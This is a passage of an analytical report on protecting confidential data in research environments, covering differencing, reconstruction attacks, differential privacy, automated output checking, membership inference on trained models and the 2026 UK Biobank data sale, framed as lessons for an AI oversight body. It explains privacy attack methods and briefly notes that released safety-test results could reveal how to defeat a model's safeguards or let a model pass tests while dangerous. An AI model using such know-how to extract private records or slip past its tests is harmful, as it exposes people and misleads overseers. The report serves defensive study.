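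| Difference: aged 90 or over | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every count in the two published rows is above ten. Subtracting one row from the other leaves one patient aged 90 or over, who has depression and whom the neighbours can probably identify. Statisticians call this differencing, and it also works on averages. In an example of Ritchie's, the mean income in a village of 16 people is £49,125, and a researcher who drops the top earner as an outlier reports £32,400 for the other 15. Since 16 × 49,125 − 15 × 32,400 = 300,000, the missing villager earned £300,000. Removing outliers is routine, so a researcher can reveal someone's income this way without intending harm.

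A checker who sees only the second table has no reason to refuse it. The table that makes it dangerous may have been released months earlier, at a different researcher's request. Ritchie's answer to whether checkers should look at past releases is "in general no", unless they suspect several near-identical outputs. The UK Government Analysis Function's guidance for government statisticians recommends keeping a log of releases and warns of a "mosaic effect", in which a reader combines individually harmless tables through the variables they share.

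A log is useful only if someone can search it. Checking a new table against 10,000 earlier outputs takes 10,000 comparisons one at a time, about 50 million for every pair, and about 170 billion for every group of three. Green and colleagues call the problem unsolvable in theory, because the table would also need checking against outputs that do not exist yet. They leave each office to decide which earlier results are worth comparing. SACRO, a free toolkit that flags risky outputs while researchers work, does not yet compare tables with one another in the version that Preen, Albashir and colleagues describe in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*.

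Ritchie doubts that differencing is much of a danger across research projects. Researchers select and recode their data in so many ways, with so little explanation, that two teams' samples seldom differ by exactly one known person. This is plausible, but the protection depends on poor documentation. An environment set up for reproduction checks would have to document exactly which records went into each result. OpenSAFELY already publishes its code, which lets readers see how two samples differ.

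Suppression does not help against differencing, and the Government Analysis Function lists rounding and random noise as better protection. But rounding can also fail. If the researcher rounds the patient counts to the nearest five, the 13 becomes 15 and the 12 becomes 10. A published 15 means the true count is between 13 and 17, and a published 10 means it is between 8 and 12, so a reader can still work out that at least one patient aged 90 or over has depression.

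### Rebuilding a database from its statistics

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved how far this kind of inference can go. Someone could ask how many people in each pair of Ann, Ben and Cara have an illness. If the answers are one for Ann and Ben, one for Ben and Cara, and two for Ann and Cara, then Ann and Cara are ill and Ben is not, even though no question was about a single person.

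The theorem also covers inaccurate answers. Suppose a database holds one secret value, 1 or 0, for each of n people. Each question asks how many people in a chosen subset have a 1, and the custodian's answer is off by no more than αn. An attacker who has answers for all 2ⁿ possible subsets can reconstruct the correct value for all but at most 4αn people. If the errors are no more than 5% of n, the attacker recovers at least 80% of the database.

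*The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof. The attacker writes down any list of guesses that fits every answer to within αn. Suppose the list is wrong about more than 4αn people. Then more than 2αn of the mistakes must go in the same direction, for example a guess of 0 where the truth is 1. One of the questions was about exactly that group, and for it the guessed and true counts differ by more than 2αn. This is impossible, because both counts must be within αn of the same published answer.

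For 100 people, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ questions, so nobody could carry out this attack. Dinur and Nissim also proved a practical version, in which the attacker needs only a number of random questions proportional to n and finds the guesses by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. This version requires more accurate answers, with errors well below √n, which is 100 for a database of 10,000 people. The questions do not have to be strictly random. Counts of people who share a few ordinary characteristics, such as eye colour, hair colour and month of birth, can be enough, although simple histograms are not.

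Even if each result an environment releases is safe on its own, the results it releases over many years may not be safe together. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) concludes that statistical offices can either add noise that grows with the number of results or limit the number of results. Trusted research environments seldom add noise, since researcher training recommends merging categories rather than altering figures, and checking each request does not limit the total number of results.

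An attacker needs fewer published results to reconstruct a small database than a large one. A few thousand tables on many different subjects are far too few to reconstruct one secret about each of millions of taxpayers. But an oversight body's file might contain the results of only 300 safety tests on one model. A few hundred exact pass rates for overlapping groups of those tests could show which ones the model failed.

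*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) objects that not every database can be uniquely rebuilt, because several may fit the same published results. That is true for a handful of tables, but where the theorem's conditions hold, every database that fits the answers agrees with the true one about most people. Attackers can also look for the guesses most likely to be right. In *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics*, Dick, Dwork and colleagues developed an attack that rebuilds whole records from published statistics and ranks them by how likely they are to be real.

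### Differential privacy

Dinur and Nissim's result led directly to differential privacy, which limits how much all the releases together can reveal about one person. Let M be a procedure that takes a database and returns a partly random result. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set R of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ R].

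Here e is the constant 2.718…, and ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. When ε is close to zero, every result is almost as likely with a given person's record as without it, so the result reveals little about that person, whatever else the reader knows.

Counts are the simplest case. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one, so the custodian can achieve ε-differential privacy by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution (a symmetrical, sharply peaked curve) with scale 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2, and the published figure for the 13 patients with depression falls within 6 of the true count 95% of the time.

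Suppose the published figure is 15. That figure is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if the true count is 13 as if it is 12. An attacker might know the diagnosis of every patient except the one over 90, and think that patient is equally likely to have the condition or not. After seeing the published figure, the attacker can be at most 62% sure of that patient's diagnosis.

Privacy losses add up. If the custodian answers a second question about the same people with fresh noise, the two likelihood ratios multiply, and e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). After k answers, the total loss is at most kε.

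| Answers released, each with ε = 0.5 | Total ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Attacker's greatest certainty, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 62% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

These figures are upper limits. A more refined calculation gives a total that grows roughly with the square root of the number of answers, if the custodian accepts a tiny probability that the limit fails.

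A custodian can also fix the total ε in advance as a "privacy budget". Bailie and Gong mention enclaves where researchers could use such a budget for many rough results or a few accurate ones. If ten answers share a total of 0.5 equally, each gets an ε of 0.05, and the noise can ordinarily be as large as 60. An error that size makes a count of 13 useless, though it hardly matters in a count of 13,000.

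Ritchie lists this weakness with rare events among the drawbacks of differential privacy, and doubts that users understand the privacy budget. Ritchie's claim that the guarantee holds only for single queries is misleading, because the guarantee weakens with each query by an amount the custodian can calculate. The protection from a threshold also weakens with each query, but nobody can calculate by how much.

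### Whether to plan for the worst case

Many practitioners think the theorems are wrong to assume an attacker who already knows a great deal, wants the secret and can choose the questions. In a trusted research environment, the custodian has vetted the people who choose the questions, and they are working on an approved project. Green and colleagues find the worst-case assumption hard to justify in real research, because there is little evidence that a count of one exposes anything about a known person.

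Ritchie objects in particular to "what if" reasoning, because a sceptic can always think of another way a table might identify somebody. Ritchie wants checkers to assume that an output is harmless, then look for a plausible chain of events that would lead to a breach. They need not consider researchers who falsify results to smuggle data out, because checkers probably could not detect such falsification and vetting is supposed to exclude such people.

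The best reply is that vetting, project approval and secure settings no longer apply once results have passed through the airlock. Anyone can combine published results, including people no custodian has vetted. The attacks also work in practice. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) describes one against Diffix, a commercial query system designed to protect the underlying data. According to Cohen and colleagues, a larger demonstration by the US Census Bureau in 2018 led it to adopt differential privacy for its 2020 census.

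The attackers of Diffix wrote their own queries, and a census office publishes a vast set of consistent tables about everyone, so neither case closely resembles a trusted research environment. The practitioners are probably right about most single releases by honest researchers. But their argument does not apply to the whole archive of released results, which nobody reviews and where the risk rises with every new result. Statistical offices have kept strict rules, partly because the rules seldom hinder research and partly because a table that merely looks revealing can damage an office's reputation.

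### Hard limits and rules of thumb

Under rules-based checking, a threshold is a hard limit, so if one cell in Amir's table contains nine people, the table can't be released. Such rules are consistent and easy to automate, and they suit official statistics, where staff produce the same tables every year. They suit research less well, because a strict rule blocks harmless findings and a loose one lets harmful ones through. Researchers can also evade them. Green and colleagues imagine a rule against publishing any figure of 0%, which would stop a researcher from reporting that nobody in a group went to college. The researcher could instead report that 37% left school without qualifications and 63% with school qualifications but nothing higher. These figures total 100%, so they reveal the same fact, but a checker might easily miss it.

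In principles-based checking, the threshold is a rule of thumb. A researcher may ask for an exception if the output discloses nothing, the detail matters to the work, and the researcher rarely makes such requests. The checker can also insist on a higher threshold for sensitive data. Because exceptions are possible, the normal threshold can be stricter than a hard limit. Someone senior decides what to do with findings that are both revealing and important, such as a finding that no child on free school meals in a study had their own computer.

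According to Ritchie's guide, 90% of requests are routine, 9% need some judgement, and 1% involve entirely new kinds of output. Green and colleagues report that by 2020 most European research data centres described themselves as principles-based, with France an exception.

Fixed rules, the older approach, are cruder than principles-based checking, but outsiders can see whether the body has followed them. This advantage matters more for an outside check on an oversight body than in ordinary research. Principles-based checking relies on cooperation and gives the checker the final say, so a checker who works for the body under examination could refuse an output because it is unwelcome rather than because it is risky.

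### One member of a population

All of these methods rely on an assumption that Bailie and Gong identified in the Five Safes, that an output describes a population. The secret is then about one member of that population, so a custodian can publish something useful without revealing the secret. For example, the average pay of 500 trainees is informative about the scheme but reveals very little about any one trainee.

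Differential privacy by definition requires adding randomness to any result that would otherwise change noticeably when one record changed. An outside check may need that kind of result, for example whether a named model passed a particular test. A differentially private yes or no answer can be correct with a probability of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 62% for an ε of 0.5, not much better than a coin toss. A minimum count of ten would rule out any answer, but it would not block a sentence explaining how to defeat the model's safeguards, because that sentence contains no count.

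## Tests of output checking and attacks on released models

Much of an output checker's work is arithmetic a computer could do, such as finding every cell below ten in a large table. Researchers have built software for this and compared it with human checkers. The results are encouraging, but few figures have been published. Other researchers have attacked trained machine-learning models to find out what a released model reveals about the people in its training data.

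### How SACRO checks a table

SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) is a toolkit with two main parts. A program called ACRO runs inside the research environment while the researcher works, and a separate viewer shows the results to staff. The toolkit cannot yet compare tables with one another.

Suppose Amir wants his table of average earnings by district. He types the usual command in Python, R or Stata with "acro" in front of it. ACRO intercepts the command, builds the table, and works out how many people each cell covers and how far the largest contributors dominate it. It then compares these figures with limits the custodian has stored in a settings file. Preen and colleagues describe default limits of a minimum count of ten, a p% rule set at 10%, and a share of less than 90% for the two largest contributors. A regression must have at least ten more observations than coefficients.

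Amir immediately sees the result and a second table of the same shape that shows why any failing cells failed. He can redesign the table, let ACRO blank out those cells, or ask for an exception. In a demonstration by Preen and colleagues, a table of grants by year and type has 24 cells, seven of which fail at least one test. The sample request for an exception reads "Trust me, I'm a professor!" ACRO records such requests but leaves a human checker to assess them. The checker opens the saved files in the viewer, which highlights the failing cells in red, and approves or rejects each output.

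A pass means only that the output has met a minimum set of tests. Researchers can also submit text and the results of analyses that ACRO does not support, and the viewer displays these with no automated assessment.

DataSHIELD, a system for analysing data held in several places, uses no human checkers. Its users never see the records and can run only a restricted set of commands. Preen and colleagues point out that some of its rules are looser than standard practice. For example, it allows minimum and maximum values, which often belong to one person.

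### Comparisons with human checkers

The most direct comparison of SACRO with human checkers comes from the Grampian Data Safe Haven, a Scottish trusted research environment that helped to test SACRO in 2023. Staff ran it on files from finished projects that researchers had already submitted for checking, and concluded that it was as accurate as a human. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, reports this conclusion but does not give the number of outputs, missed risks or false alarms.

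Past human decisions are also an imperfect standard. If the checker and the software both miss a table that would reveal confidential information when subtracted from an earlier one, the comparison records agreement on a wrong decision. A stronger test would plant known disclosures among realistic outputs and count how many the checker and the software each find. The developers' automated tests run more than 99% of the Python code, which is good evidence that the program works as they intended, but not that it catches most disclosures.

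A larger trial took place at the ONS Secure Research Service, where two people must independently check every output by hand. The DARE UK programme gave £46,760 to the trial, called SOAR (Semi-Automated Output Assessment and Review), which began in early 2025 and ran for just over a year. ONS staff wanted to know whether researchers could use SACRO remotely, how well it identified risks compared with manual checking, and whether it could become part of routine work. Partway through, DARE UK reported that the Python version and the viewer worked inside the service, but that the Stata and R versions had compatibility problems. By then, three outside organisations had agreed to try the tools.

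DARE UK announced the final reports from SOAR and five related projects in 2026. Its main findings from them were that people and processes mattered as much as the technology, and that governance, policy and coordination still hindered wider use. DARE UK's *SOAR*, a summary written after the trial, describes "valuable insights" into the tool's effectiveness but gives no detection rate or estimate of the time saved. The case for the software therefore rests mainly on its design and Grampian's favourable verdict.

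Users have reported mostly mundane problems. Green writes that SACRO failed for some users because their statistical software was too old. It also could not interpret a Stata command that creates categories and runs a regression in one step, so users had to split the command in two. Faults like these delay researchers but are unlikely to endanger anyone's privacy, because users notice them immediately. An undetected disclosure would be much more serious, and user feedback is a poor way to find one.

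Another trial, at the UK Data Service's SecureLab, was due to finish in October 2026. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* says the trial would assess the tool against existing accreditation requirements, including those under the Digital Economy Act, and recommend how to bring it into everyday use.

The usual argument for automating output checks is speed, since checking could take more than ten days at some busy environments in 2023. For an outside check on an oversight body, the viewer's record of decisions may matter more than speed. The body and the checkers could agree on the settings file in advance, and anyone with access to the record would see if an officer had refused a table that passed every test.

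### Why a trained model is harder to check

A machine-learning model consists largely of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a computer adjusts until the model reproduces patterns in its training data. A hospital might train one on patients' records to recognise early cancers, then ask to take it out through the airlock. At first sight the model resembles a regression, which checkers usually approve easily.

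Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues (2023), in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*, explain why the comparison with regression is misleading. A very large regression might have a hundred coefficients, while a machine-learning model can have millions of parameters in a file that no person can read. Some models, including support vector machines, store some of their training records, so anyone who receives the model also receives those records. Researchers also build these models to make accurate predictions about individuals. With so many parameters, a model may fit an unusual patient closely enough to expose them.

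Even the meaning of "disclosure" is uncertain for models. Ritchie and colleagues reproduce a face that researchers reconstructed from a model trained on public images. The face is blurred and differs from the original photograph, but people are good at recognising faces from imperfect copies. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, may have many end points, each of which reveals something about everyone in a small group. A checker would worry about one such statement in a table, but there is no agreed way to judge thousands of them in a model.

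The form of release also affects the risk. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between releasing a model's weights and offering a query service, where the provider keeps the model and users receive only its answers. Recipients of the weights can copy them and examine them without limit, and the provider cannot take them back. With a query service, the provider can restrict the questions or shut the service down. But users can spread queries over many accounts, and some attacks succeed even when the service returns only a category such as "high risk".

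### Who was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained only on people with heart failure, confirming that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis.

The attack works because a model often behaves differently on records it was trained on, for example by giving more confident predictions. The attacker needs a copy of the person's record, or much of it, and checks how the model responds to it. In many versions, the attacker also trains reference models on similar data to learn what a normal response looks like.

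Early results caused alarm. In 2017 Reza Shokri and colleagues used this approach on models trained on hospital discharge records from Texas. Their attack correctly judged whether a record was in the training data more than 70% of the time. Half the records in the test were, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

Real attackers rarely have such good odds. Suppose a model was trained on 1,000 patients out of 100,000 in a region, and an attack flags 70% of the members but also 30% of everyone else. It would flag 700 members and 29,700 non-members, so only about 2% of the people flagged would have been in the training data. Smith and colleagues cite two papers from 2023 that found that claims about membership inference are often vastly overstated. They attribute this to a focus on image models and a neglect of context.

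An average can also make a model look safer than it is. An attack that is right about 51% of 10,000 people might expose everyone very slightly. But it would get the same score if it identified 200 people with certainty and guessed at random about the other 9,800. Those 200 would probably be outliers, such as patients with rare diseases. Brännvall and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for the most vulnerable records, including how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags very few people.

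Models trained on health records in these environments are often much simpler than the image models in the research literature. Smith and colleagues tested models based on decision trees across a range of datasets and settings. They could predict "with high accuracy" which settings would make a model among the most revealing of its type, but their report gives no figures for this. They also found that this risk was only weakly related to how well the model performed. If that holds more widely, researchers can often choose a safer model without losing much performance.

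This work led to SACRO-ML, a companion toolkit for checking models. It examines a model's type and settings before training, then runs attacks on the finished model and writes a risk report for staff. DARE UK's *VISTA accelerating the safe use of AI in health data research* says that an NHS environment in the East of England piloted the toolkit on sample models, as part of a project with test cases in heart failure and cardiometabolic disease. DARE UK's summary of the finished project, *VISTA*, reports that the team safely trained models and exported outputs from them, but gives no success rates for the attacks.

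Guidance has advanced faster than published measurements. In *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026) make 28 recommendations covering a project from design to release, and advise teams to attack a model before releasing it. They sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm it could do. The Finnish health data authority, Findata, relies on a questionnaire about how the applicant built the model and plans to use it. One of its many questions covers attack testing.

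### When an attack fails

A failed attack may mean that a model is safe or that the attack was weak. Brännvall and colleagues give an example in which a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If the model was trained on 1,000 records, the test will flag about one by chance even when the model reveals nothing. Three or more false flags would occur in about 8% of such tests. If the model exposed two people, the tester would expect about three flags and could easily dismiss them as chance.

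Brännvall and colleagues want testers to treat these attacks like laboratory instruments and establish in advance how small a leak each attack can detect. One method is to add invented records, called canaries, to the training data and see whether the attack finds them. They also want the testing to be sufficiently independent of the decision to release the model. Such work is more pressing because draft European guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026, require the risk to be insignificant for every individual but give no method for validating a test.

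Differential privacy complements these attacks by setting an upper limit on what a model can reveal, while a successful attack shows a minimum. A strict limit often makes a large model's predictions too inaccurate, so developers choose a looser one, and the true leakage may be well below it.

The same reasoning applies when an oversight body finds no dangerous behaviour in an AI model. Anyone doing an inference check would have to ask how dangerous the model could be and still pass the body's tests.

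### The Medicare release of 2016

In August 2016 the Australian Department of Health put the medical billing records of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, on a public website. The department had removed names, encrypted the identity numbers of patients and doctors, and altered dates by up to two weeks.

Culnane and Rubinstein, the critics of the Five Safes, examined the file with Vanessa Teague, their colleague at the University of Melbourne. In September they worked out how to reverse the encryption of the doctors' numbers, and the department took the file down. In late 2017 they showed that patients could be identified too, without breaking the encryption. A few known facts, such as a patient's year of birth and the approximate dates of operations or childbirths, could single out one record. Using public information, they found unique matches for seven prominent Australians,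 including three current or former members of parliament and a footballer.

A unique match did not prove identity, because 90% of Australians were not in the file and one of them might have had the same medical history. But if the match was right, anyone who had kept a copy of the file could read years of that person's billing records. The case is strong evidence against relying on de-identification alone to protect detailed records. It shows little about how well a trusted research environment would have protected the same file, because the release had none of the other controls.

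The researchers had to find suitable facts about each person and match them to the records. AI is making some of this work easier. Brännvall and colleagues report that language models can now match free-text records about the same person at scale. This is a particular problem for an oversight body, whose evidence may include incident reports and interviews with a company's staff. Removing an employee's name from an interview leaves the events they describe and the way they talk, so a passage that seems anonymous at release may be traceable a few years later.

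AI might also help check outputs, particularly text, but the SACRO trials provide no evidence on this because SACRO checks tables and regressions with fixed calculations rather than a language model.

### Motives, insiders and the other controls

Laboratory attacks measure what someone who receives a model could do, but they give almost no evidence of how many recipients would try. The people who carry out these attacks are trying to succeed and usually have the data they need, while a real attacker also needs a motive. Ritchie and colleagues note that most researchers inside an environment have no incentive to hide records in their results, because they can already read those records. Someone outside who receives the model can't read them, and so has more to gain from an attack.

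They are also weak evidence about dishonest insiders. Grampian's comparison used ordinary requests from past projects, presumably made by researchers who wanted to follow the rules. A researcher who wanted to steal records might hide them among a model's millions of parameters, or bypass the airlock by photographing the screen.

None of these experiments tested the five controls together. Vetting may deter the people most likely to attempt an attack, and monitoring may catch them before they submit anything, so tests of outputs alone may exaggerate the danger. A realistic trial would plant a harmless secret in a working facility and ask a few accredited researchers to smuggle it out without the staff knowing. The number who succeeded would be a better measure of how well the controls work together than another test of a model or a table.

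## Breaches, delays, costs and public opinion in working environments

A real theft tests all five controls together, which no experiment on a single table or model can do. One came to light in April 2026 at UK Biobank, a charity that holds medical, genetic and lifestyle data on 500,000 volunteers and says its access procedures follow the Five Safes. In June, UK Biobank (2026) published the findings of an Oversight Committee set up by its board, in enough detail to show what each control did and failed to do.

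### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to warn that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download free. Three seemed to offer records about individual volunteers. Staff approached one seller as a potential buyer and received screenshots, from which they could tell which research project had received those records.

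| What the listing offered | Project the data came from | Explanation from the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Records on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses | Second Xiangya Hospital | A postgraduate who was not registered on the project used a colleague's login |
| Code for extracting protein measures, with a screenshot of records | Screenshot: Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital. Dataset obtained from the seller: a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital | None that accounts for the screenshot |
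| Unclear; a sample held some health outcomes | Tongji Hospital | A temporary employee who was not registered used a researcher's login |

The records had no names, addresses or NHS numbers. The technology minister Ian Murray told the Commons that they could include gender, age, month and year of birth, socioeconomic status, habits and measurements from biological samples (Times Higher Education, *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*, 2026). Alibaba took the listings down, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data. But a firm working for UK Biobank obtained the Tongji records, so at least one seller could supply the data.

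The committee admits that it relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and had little chance to check it. It does not know who the sellers were working for or what they wanted. The lack of verification matters most for Second Xiangya, whose project had run for several years and had already downloaded data under older rules. The belief that the records for sale came from the platform, and not from an old copy, therefore rests largely on the hospital's account. UK Biobank has begun to review the platform's logs back to mid-2024, which may show where the records came from, although the committee warns that the logs may be incomplete.

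### How records left as results

From 2012, UK Biobank sent de-identified data to approved researchers, whose institutions signed a contract to keep the data secure and delete it after the project. It opened its online Research Analysis Platform to all researchers in 2021, mainly because whole genomes were too large to download. In mid-2024, it made the platform the normal way to access all other data too. That August, engineers marked all the source files as non-downloadable.

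Researchers still had to download their results, since journals require them, and nobody checked what the results contained. A user could open the records, alter the file and save it as an analysis. The platform then treated the file as the user's own work and allowed the download. The rules prohibited this and were covered in compulsory training, but no technical control enforced them. The company that ran the platform looked for unusual downloads after they had happened.

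In two of the three cases, a borrowed login got someone past both the vetting and the computer controls, and there was no output check. Murray told the Commons that an accredited organisation had made a "legitimate download" and that this was not a cyber-attack. In the Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026), a peer quoted the remark and refused to blame a few individuals when the platform allowed downloads. The peer was right about the design, but "legitimate" is an odd description of the export, because the two people whom the hospitals identified had no right to be on the platform.

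In an annex to the committee's report, UK Biobank sets out what it did under each of the five headings. The right-hand column compares this with the events of April.

| Heading | UK Biobank's control | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Approval only for health research in the public interest | The projects had approval; the sellers had other purposes |
| People | Vetting of all researchers | Unregistered people used registered accounts |
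| Settings | A contract with strict security requirements | Users broke the contract |
| Data | De-identification | No known case of a seller or buyer identifying a volunteer |
| Outputs | Review of researchers' publications | Nobody reviewed the files that left |

The last row explains most of the failure. HDR UK, the national institute for health data research, defines safe outputs in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* as results that staff check before release. UK Biobank used the same heading for reading papers after publication, which would be too late to stop a stolen file from leaving. Its entry under "settings" was a promise by the user's employer. UK Biobank designed these procedures for 2012, when the software for secure environments was not available, but it was still presenting them as its Five Safes in 2026, five years after the platform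 opened.

A month before the listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential wrote in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to lack output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. UK Biobank also knew about the gap. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep family doctors' records off the platform until output checks existed. Everything else, including hospital diagnoses, stayed on the platform without them. NHS England could withhold its records until it was satisfied, but the volunteers had handed theirs over years before. This is good evidence that a custodian will tolerate a known weakness until it faces an objection from somebody who can withhold something.

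### An inquiry by insiders

Three of the Oversight Committee's five members chaired UK Biobank committees, including the one that approves access. The other two were external members of the charity's information governance committee. The Oversight Committee's secretary was the charity's general counsel, who had helped manage the response and was one of the executives the committee interviewed. An outside risk expert, whom the report does not name, attended the interviews and wrote a separate commentary.

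The result is franker than this arrangement might suggest. The committee apologised, found that executives had told the board and the volunteers too late, and made nine recommendations, all of which the board accepted. The risk expert added that loss or publication of data was already at the top of the charity's list of strategic risks, that staff were overstretched, and that outdated infrastructure slowed the flow of information. The committee was gentler about the missing output check. It explained that manual checks would need too many people and that an automated system was coming, but it barely examined whether the board should have accepted that reasoning in 2024, which is probably where an outside inquiry would have started.

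When the committee reported, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, was making two sets of enquiries. One was about the incident generally, and UK Biobank had answered the office's questions by the 5 May deadline. In the other, the office's criminal investigators were examining whether a third party had committed an offence under the Data Protection Act 2018. The committee recorded no finding from either. UK Biobank banned four hospitals, but said it might reconsider the bans on the two in the unexplained second case.

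A ban is a serious penalty for a hospital with several projects, but much less serious for a temporary employee who never had access to lose. A British prosecution would be hard to enforce against someone in China.

### Why few recorded breaches may mean little

UK Biobank paid for monitoring of the internet and the dark web, and had other controls intended to reveal exposed data, but none of them detected any of the listings. The risk expert wrote that without the anonymous email the charity might never have known about them, in which case its record would have shown no thefts of data for sale.

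Accidental leaks had already shown the same weakness. Journals and funders increasingly want researchers to publish their code, and some researchers published volunteers' data along with it, usually on the code-sharing site GitHub. Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website* notes that UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026 that this had happened dozens of times. Enforcement consisted of finding the files afterwards and sending takedown notices, according to The Next Web, and anybody could have copied them in the meantime. Collins (2026), the charity's chief executive, replied to the March reports that in 14 years it had no evidence of anyone being identified unwillingly (a participant had cooperated in a demonstration for the Guardian). This is somewhat reassuring, but a person who recognised a neighbour in a leaked file would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

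Hospitals are a rough comparison, although their breaches involve clinical records, not research data. IBTimes UK's *NHS Data Breach Crisis Revealed as Only 400 of Almost 3,000 Cases* (2026) reports that NHS trusts investigated 2,914 breaches from 2021 onwards and referred 409 of them (14%) to the regulator, and that trusts monitored access in different ways. Counting only referrals would miss the other 86% of breaches, and a trust that rarely checks who opened a record will seem safer than one that checks every day.

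Suppose a hypothetical research environment has hosted 800 projects, about as many as are live in the ONS Secure Research Service, and has never recorded a serious breach. If its staff would notice every breach, the true rate is unlikely to be above 0.4%, or three projects in 800, because a higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of such a clean record. If they would notice only one breach in ten, the true rate could be as high as 3.7%, or about 30 projects, by the same test. Nobody knows the real detection rate for any of these facilities. UK Biobank's own monitoring caught none of the three listings, and although three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate, they hardly suggest a high one.

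So the case for environments with output checks has to rest more on their design than on their incident counts. A table with a row for each of 500,000 people would not get past the two checkers at ONS, and an intruder who borrowed a researcher's OpenSAFELY login would get only aggregate results. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes an airlock at another large British health study. If the hospitals' accounts are true, any of these arrangements would probably have stopped the Xianyu exports. But an airlock log would not record an intruder photographing the screen, which matters where the log is the main evidence of misuse.

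UK Biobank could trace its stolen tables because the identifiers in them pointed to particular projects. An oversight body could mark its tables in a similar way, but the marks would not help it trace a company's secret that a checker had repeated from memory.

### Copies outside the platform

The committee concluded that the incident should not be possible again once output checks are in place. This is too optimistic given the committee's own figures. About 1,500 institutions downloaded data under the old rules. Around 700 have not confirmed that they deleted the data when their contracts ended, and about 200 still have exemptions from the 2024 restriction. In April 2026, some 1,200 unfinished projects legitimately held downloaded data, the last of them until April 2027.

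Changes to UK Biobank's platform will not affect these copies. Its contract allows it to audit institutions, and the committee wants it to do so according to risk, but an auditor would struggle to tell whether a file had been deleted or hidden. The committee also wants outside research on how easily someone could identify the volunteers, taking account of the latest AI models. If identification becomes easier, data that seemed reasonably safe when researchers downloaded them in 2015 will become less safe, and UK Biobank will have no way to recall them. For a custodian starting from nothing, such as an AI oversight body, the simplest precaution is never to distribute copies.

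### Seven months without access

UK Biobank suspended the platform on 23 April at the government's request, stopping all running analyses. It emailed 28,582 researchers about the suspension and said they could expect to return in early May.

At that stage, Collins planned to limit the size of the files researchers could export and to monitor exports every day. A size limit would stop someone from taking half a million complete records in one file, but not from taking a few columns or making many small downloads. By June the committee had decided that the platform should stay closed until it had a proper output check, which would probably be manual at first.

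The next plan was to reopen in stages from September. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers they would not be able to download results at first. Manual checks with "only limited capacity" would follow later in the year, and automated checks by early 2027. Returning researchers could therefore finish an analysis but would have to wait to publish it. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* added three conditions. Outside experts had to vouch for the platform's security, the public bodies that supply health records had to approve, and each project and institution had to be up to date with its training, annual reports and deletion of old data.

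The platform was still closed at the end of September. On 22 October Collins announced that an independent security firm had found it secure and that UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies, according to the Chinese news outlet Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). By 26 November the University of Manchester had invited researchers to hear about the "staged reopening" in mid-December and to discuss what they could take off the platform (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

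The closure had by then lasted seven months. UK Biobank extended all projects by six months and paid for data storage during the closure, but researchers had already complained about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded milestones. Other delays will last longer. The next data release is due in the first half of 2027, according to UK Biobank's *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026). Family doctors' records also have to wait for the output checks. The government approved their use in February 2026, and they could double the number of recorded cases of common conditions.

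On the day of the suspension, the government promised new guidance on the control of research data (UK government, 2026), which appeared on 2 July. *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2026) sets out how the government expects government-funded holders of human genetic data to decide who gets access, which cyber and personnel security requirements apply, and what to consider when an applicant is overseas. The Health Research Authority, which regulates health research, welcomed the guidance in *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which describes a combination of secure data environments, controls on international access, and security measures based on the Five Safes. Naming the Five Safes again adds little after a failure at a charity that already said it followed them. The requirement for a secure environment is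 more useful because an inspector can check whether one exists.

### What output checks cost

UK Biobank waited for an automated system mainly because it estimated that checking outputs by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Outside consultants began work on the specification in March 2025, the charity invited bids in February 2026, and it expected the decision-making part to be working between April and June 2027. The plan therefore left outputs unchecked for two years while the automated system was being prepared.

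Eighty checkers is a lot for one charity, but it is only one for about every 360 researchers on the mailing list. At an assumed cost of £50,000 a year each, the total would be £4 million a year, or £140 per researcher. Manual checks look affordable given that the research funder Wellcome had provided £20 million to set up the platform, and that nobody could use the data for seven months. They would still have been slow. Waits of ten days or more, as at some busy environments, are painful for someone who needs many small results to decide what to try next.

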